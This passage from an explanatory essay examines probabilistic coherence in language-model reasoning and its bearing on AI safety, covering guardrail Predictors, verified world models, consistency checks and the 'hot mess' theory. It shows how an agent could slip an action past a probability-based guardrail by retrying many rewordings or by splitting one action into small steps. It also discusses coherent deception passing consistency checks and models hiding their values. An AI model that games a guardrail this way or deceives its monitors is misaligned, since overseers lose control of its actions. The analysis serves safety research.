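LEAP improved forecasts of real quantities and events. The language model receives each piece of evidence separately and estimates how strongly it supports each possible answer. The program combines these estimates by Bayes' rule. On one set of questions, the language model's Brier score was 0.269 when it forecast from all the evidence together, and LEAP lowered this to 0.206. Giving the language model LEAP's starting probability along with all the evidence lowered the score only to 0.251. LEAP improved the Brier score for three of five language models and made almost no difference for the other two. It also used about twice as much text per question.

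The advantage of a separate program may shrink as language models get better at probability. In one comparison, Filbry and colleagues found that modern reasoning models did about as well updating their own beliefs as they did within a strict framework that fixed much of the calculation. The researchers still recommend keeping an explicit record of the beliefs, so that people can inspect it and separate conversations can share it.

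*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) uses small models only for training. A language model wrote probabilistic programs for 14,912 imaginary situations, and the researchers trained smaller language models to give the programs' answers directly. The trained models came closer to the programs' answers in new kinds of situations, and also to people's judgments. Answering directly is much faster than writing and running a program for each question, but the answers are no longer guaranteed to be coherent.

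### When the model has the wrong variables

BIRD assumes that its list of factors is complete. Qiu and colleagues tested it without removing the cases it couldn't handle. No factor on the list applied to about 12% of the test cases, and BIRD's F1 score was 0.42. Forcing BIRD to match every case to some factor raised the score to 0.53.

Adding factors can make the answers worse. ANCHOR scored about 0.60, but a version that used a long list of factors without grouping related ones scored 0.40. A long list contains overlapping factors, such as "busy road" and "heavy traffic", and a model that treats them as independent counts the same evidence twice. ANCHOR groups such factors under a hidden variable, so each additional factor in a group counts for less.

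The ten news sites that repeated a single report about a bridge led to the same error. LEAP guards against it by asking the language model where each piece of evidence came from and keeping only one from each source. Without this step, its Brier score worsened from 0.206 to 0.230. Without a starting probability, it worsened to 0.281, compared with 0.269 for the language model alone. A coherent model that lacks an important part can do worse than an informal guess.

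Wong and colleagues' system makes subtler mistakes. It might generate a plain-language description in which a team's average speed decides the race, then write a program that doesn't take an average. It couldn't handle remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers supplied code for reasoning about the order of events. The final check confirms that the program runs, but doesn't test whether it describes the situation correctly.

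A designer could have the system write several models for the same question and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works only if the models differ enough to expose each other's mistakes. Wong and colleagues found that their models were often too similar to each other and to the examples in the prompt.

### When two models disagree

Suppose a town's planning system builds one model to decide whether to lay sandbags around the town hall, and another to decide whether to insure it. The sandbag model includes rainfall and the height of the river, and gives a flood a probability of 0.10. The insurance model also includes an old dam upstream, and gives a flood a probability of 0.16. Although each model is coherent, the system's beliefs as a whole are incoherent, since a bettor can buy half a ticket on a flood at 0.10 and sell half a ticket at 0.16 for a guaranteed profit of 0.03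 per unit staked.

The town can lose money even if nobody bets against it. Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage. Sandbags would prevent the damage for $12,000, and insurance would cover it for $15,000. Under the sandbag model, protection is worth $10,000, so the system turns down the sandbags. Under the insurance model, it is worth $16,000, so the system buys the insurance. The town has paid $3,000 more than it needed to, whether or not the river floods.

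Averaging the two probabilities might not give a sensible answer, even though it would make the models agree. Suppose the insurance model puts the probability that the dam is in poor condition at 0.2, and the probability of a flood at 0.40 if it is and 0.10 if it isn't. The overall probability of a flood is then 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16. The sandbag model left out the dam and so assumed it was sound, and its figure of 0.10 is right only in that case. The system should therefore use 0.16 in both models. The disagreement is useful here because it helps the system find the variable that the sandbag model left out.

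Correcting a shared credence also changes other credences. If the sandbag model gives a road closure a probability of 0.8 in a flood and 0.05 otherwise, raising the probability of a flood from 0.10 to 0.16 raises the probability of a closure from 0.125 to 0.17. Any other model that includes the road may need to change too.

To find such clashes, the system has to keep its old models and recognize when they share a claim, even if it is worded as "a flood" in one and "the river bursting its banks" in another. Making the models agree on everything they share still guarantees only local consistency, as with the beliefs about Ann, Ben and Cara.

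A system could avoid the loops that cause this problem by letting each new model share variables with only one earlier model, and copying the joint distribution of those variables from it. But a question about both the road and the dam might need variables from two earlier models. The system would then have to merge those models, and if it kept merging, it would end up with the large model it was trying to avoid.

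## Would more coherent beliefs make an AI system safer?

The town with two flood models wasted $3,000 because its planning system gave a flood two different probabilities. Incoherence could do more harm in an AI system that uses probabilities to decide which actions are safe, so some researchers want to give such systems beliefs that are as coherent as possible. Others point out that a system with coherent beliefs can still pursue bad goals, and that one too incoherent to pursue any goal for long might be less dangerous.

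### The Scientist AI

The research organization LawZero is developing a design called the Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a probability. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim to train the Predictor toward a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from updating a fixed prior over explanations of the world by Bayes' rule on a fixed set of data. The training does not reward the Predictor for pleasing users or for what happens after people act on its answers.

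In the Predictor's data, most text counts as evidence that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true. A statement on the Flat Earth Society's website is recorded as something the society said, and its truth is a separate, hidden variable. This could prevent the conflicts that arise when a model imitates authors who disagree, because users can ask the Predictor whether a claim is true, not just what somebody would write about it.

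The posterior is a single distribution, so its answers are coherent. The Predictor only approximates it, and Bengio and colleagues accept that it will "never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". They describe its quick, direct answers as "potentially incoherent". In a slower method, another learned component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, and how probable the answer is if the statement is true or if it is false. The program then averages the results.

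Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant and wants to restart a pump. The Explainer proposes that a relief valve may be stuck. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.1, and gives a spill a probability of 0.10 if the valve is stuck and 0.005 if it isn't. The average is

$$0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.9 \times 0.005 = 0.0145.$$

Averaging doesn't guarantee coherence. The Explainer might instead have proposed that a tank is nearly full. Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.2, and puts the chance of a spill at 0.07 if the tank is nearly full and 0.005 otherwise. The average chance of a spill is then 0.018. Training is supposed to remove such differences by penalizing inconsistent probabilities. Ordinary language models aren't trained this way, and when Potash tested them, splitting a question into cases often made the estimate worse.

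### A guardrail that depends on a probability

One job for the Predictor is to act as a guardrail for an agent. Before the agent acts, a program asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if the agent acts, and how likely it is if the agent does nothing. Call these probabilities $p_1$ and $p_0$. The program blocks the action if the rise in log-odds reaches a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ \ge\ \alpha.$$

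Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.010 to a spill if the pump stays off. The table adds two direct answers to the two averages.

| Source of the probability | Spill if the pump restarts | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to "How likely is a spill?" | 0.014 | 0.34 | Allow |
| Direct answer to "Estimate the probability of a spill" | 0.019 | 0.65 | Block |
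| Average over whether the valve is stuck | 0.0145 | 0.38 | Allow |
| Average over whether the tank is nearly full | 0.018 | 0.60 | Block |

The four probabilities lie within half a percentage point of each other, yet the agent may restart the pump in two cases and not in the other two. Differences of this size are realistic. The rewording noise Potash measured ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 on the same scale, though for less extreme probabilities. Rewording does no harm if it shifts $p_1$ and $p_0$ by the same amount in log-odds, since only the difference counts.

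An agent that can choose its wording could exploit the noise. Suppose the correct rise is 0.8, so the guardrail should block the action, but each wording adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single request gets through about 16% of the time. An agent that tries ten wordings gets at least one through 82% of the time. If the guardrail averages the ten estimates instead of judging each separately, the action gets through less than 0.1% of the time.

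But if the estimated rise is 0.4 too low under every wording, both the averaged guardrail and a perfectly coherent one with the same error will usually allow the action.

### What the theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. Their main result is a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They count a Predictor as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm, over the whole period of use, by more than an acceptable amount. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then at every stage of training,

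$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \ \le\ C \times R.$$

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This is because the share of dangerous Predictors in each band after training is at most *C* × *R*, so the overall share is too.

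The difficult part is showing that *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that *C* should be small because training never compares Predictors by the consequences of using them, so training could favor dangerous ones only by accident.

For *R*, they argue that a serious harm would require many errors that all help the same plan. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

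Real errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly classifies flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 messages for that one reason, and the share of Predictors with this flaw could be far higher than 10^−20,000. Coherence could make such a flaw more dangerous, because a coherent reasoner applies a mistaken belief everywhere it is relevant. Bengio and colleagues note that their argument weakens if the harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors commonly vary.

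The theorem doesn't require the Predictor to be accurate. The paper separately assumes that, with enough training, the Predictor's answers come arbitrarily close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives. Approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard in general, so this training could require more computation than anyone has. The exceptions might also include the rare questions on which safety depends.

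Even the exact posterior might not make a good guardrail. Suppose the agent takes ten actions, each of which raises the log-odds of a spill by just under 0.5. The guardrail allows each one, but together they can raise the probability of a spill from 1% to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable. They also use the posterior to define which Predictors are dangerous, so the theorem doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

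Coherence sometimes doesn't settle the answer, because announcing a prediction can change the outcome. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would discourage everyone enough to make her chance 0.1, and an answer of 0.9 would encourage everyone enough to make it 0.9. Bengio and colleagues would let the surrounding program choose between such answers using rules that people have audited. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any such choice, and proposes reporting a range fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability with no announcement to the value that repeated announcements would lead to. If the founder's chance would be 0.3 with no announcement,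 and repeated announcements would lower it to 0.1, the answer is "0.1 to 0.3".

### World models that people can check

The Predictor is expressive, and its training aims for coherence but doesn't guarantee it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying on an explicit model instead. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For the chemical plant, the world model might cover the pumps, valves and tanks, and the specification might limit the probability of a spill to one in a million per year.

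They argue mainly that testing can't provide this much assurance, because it covers only the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every case in the model. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

The world may be too complex to model well enough, but Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of *n* steps, a system that is safe according to the model is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 90% if $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, but only about 37% if $\epsilon$ is 0.001. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on $\epsilon$, which the proof doesn't provide.

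One proposal handles human behavior, which is especially hard to predict, by listing everything people might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This avoids false precision, but if the list is long, few useful actions may meet that requirement.

They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to be a serious danger would need to plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't show that people could check such a model, since the system's knowledge might be spread through a large neural network. They reply more convincingly that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

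Researchers still treat such models as a goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as a research direction but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model through experience while building a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to check. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error this kind of simplification introduces.

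Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a program based on these ideas. The program originally aimed to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, according to its revised plan (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026). The organizers intended this to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". AI then advanced faster than they expected, and they came to see timely international agreement as less likely. They moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building general tools for modeling and proof.

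According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency canceled a planned round of projects on physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Software suits this method well because the code itself contains much of the information needed to verify it. Success on these projects would not show whether a verified world model could keep a general-purpose AI system safe.

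### Checks without an answer key

Coherence can help people oversee a system even if nobody has a model of the world or knows the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that broke simple logical rules. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse over time, although a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

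In each case at least one answer must be wrong, and a person can see this without playing chess better than the engine or knowing the future. Experiments support this use of coherence, but a system that passes the checks may still have bad goals.

### Coherent and bad

Andrews extends the Dutch book approach from credences to choices. Under certain conditions, a system's choices between risky options are consistent exactly when some prior and some utility function (a numerical measure of how much the system values each outcome) would explain them. Andrews warns that "both could be terrible", so other tests are still necessary. In an experiment Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods more consistently than people did. Its average score was above 0.997, where 1 means nearly or fully consistent, but few would take this as evidence that it had good judgment.

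In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues studied language models' choices across many scenarios and found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, in that their choices fit a single utility function better. Some of the resulting values were unwelcome. This is experimental evidence that an AI system can have coherent preferences without having good values, although the study measured stated preferences, which may not predict what a model will do.

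Coherent values do have one advantage for oversight. If a system's preferences fit one utility function, researchers can predict many of its choices from a few answers and look for bad values before the system acts on them. Mazeika and colleagues propose to study and change models' values in this way. This approach won't work if the system is hiding its values.

A system that deceives consistently can pass any test that only compares its answers with each other. For example, conditioning a coherent set of beliefs about the chemical plant on the false claim that the relief valve works gives another probability distribution, so no Dutch book exists against it. A system that answered from this distribution would put the probability of a spill at 0.005 instead of 0.0145, however the question was worded.

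Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor's answers have to fit the data as well as each other. If the maintenance log records a stuck valve, an answer that the valve was working requires another explanation for the log entry, and then for everything connected with that explanation. A given prior and dataset have only one posterior, so even a coherent lie departs from the training target. This is a good reason to train on more than coherence, but it is weaker where the data provide little evidence, because there is less for a lie to explain away.

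They also want the Predictor to reason through written statements that people can inspect, but acknowledge that the network could contain knowledge that never appears in words. Nobody has tested the reply on a trained Scientist AI.

### Would a muddled system be less dangerous?

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, which he called the "hot mess" theory of intelligence. If so, an advanced AI system might be more likely to fail erratically than to pursue a wrong goal steadily. His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey recorded people's impressions and did not measure how these systems actually behave.

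Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models. They divided a model's error into bias, the part that is the same in every attempt, and variance, the part that changes:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

"Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent should transfer $100. One agent always transfers $120, and another transfers $80 or $120 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 400, but error-incoherence is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

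Variance between runs is different from incoherence between credences. A model that always gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation has no variance, but its credences are incoherent, so a bettor can exploit it. If a model instead gives them 0.3 and 0.7 in one run and 0.6 and 0.4 in the next, its credences vary a lot but are coherent within each run.

Hägele and colleagues ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This held even across repeated attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

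Variance can fall while making up a larger share of a model's error. If squared bias falls from 40 to 4 and variance from 60 to 16, error-incoherence rises from 60% to 80%, even though the model is much more reliable. Variance is also easier to remove than bias in some settings. Averaging several answers cut variance in proportion to the number averaged. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for actions in the world, which an agent can't repeat and average. Still, developers who want reliable products have good reason to look for other ways to remove variance.

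The experiments also leave out the most worrying case, in which developers train a model toward the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals in their tasks were well specified. They worry that if a goal were wrong, consistent pursuit of it would account for most of the error as models improve. Their results therefore don't show that incoherence would protect people from a capable system with a bad goal. Erratic behavior isn't safe either. They compare it to the cause of an industrial accident, and an agent that runs a chemical plant could cause a spill without having a bad goal.

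The "hot mess" research didn't measure whether models with more coherent credences also behave more consistently, so it provides little evidence about whether to make a guardrail's beliefs coherent. A guardrail can have coherent credences without pursuing any goal of its own, as Bengio and colleagues intend for their Predictor. But they acknowledge that someone could build the Predictor into an agent, and its predictions would then help the agent pursue whatever goal it had.
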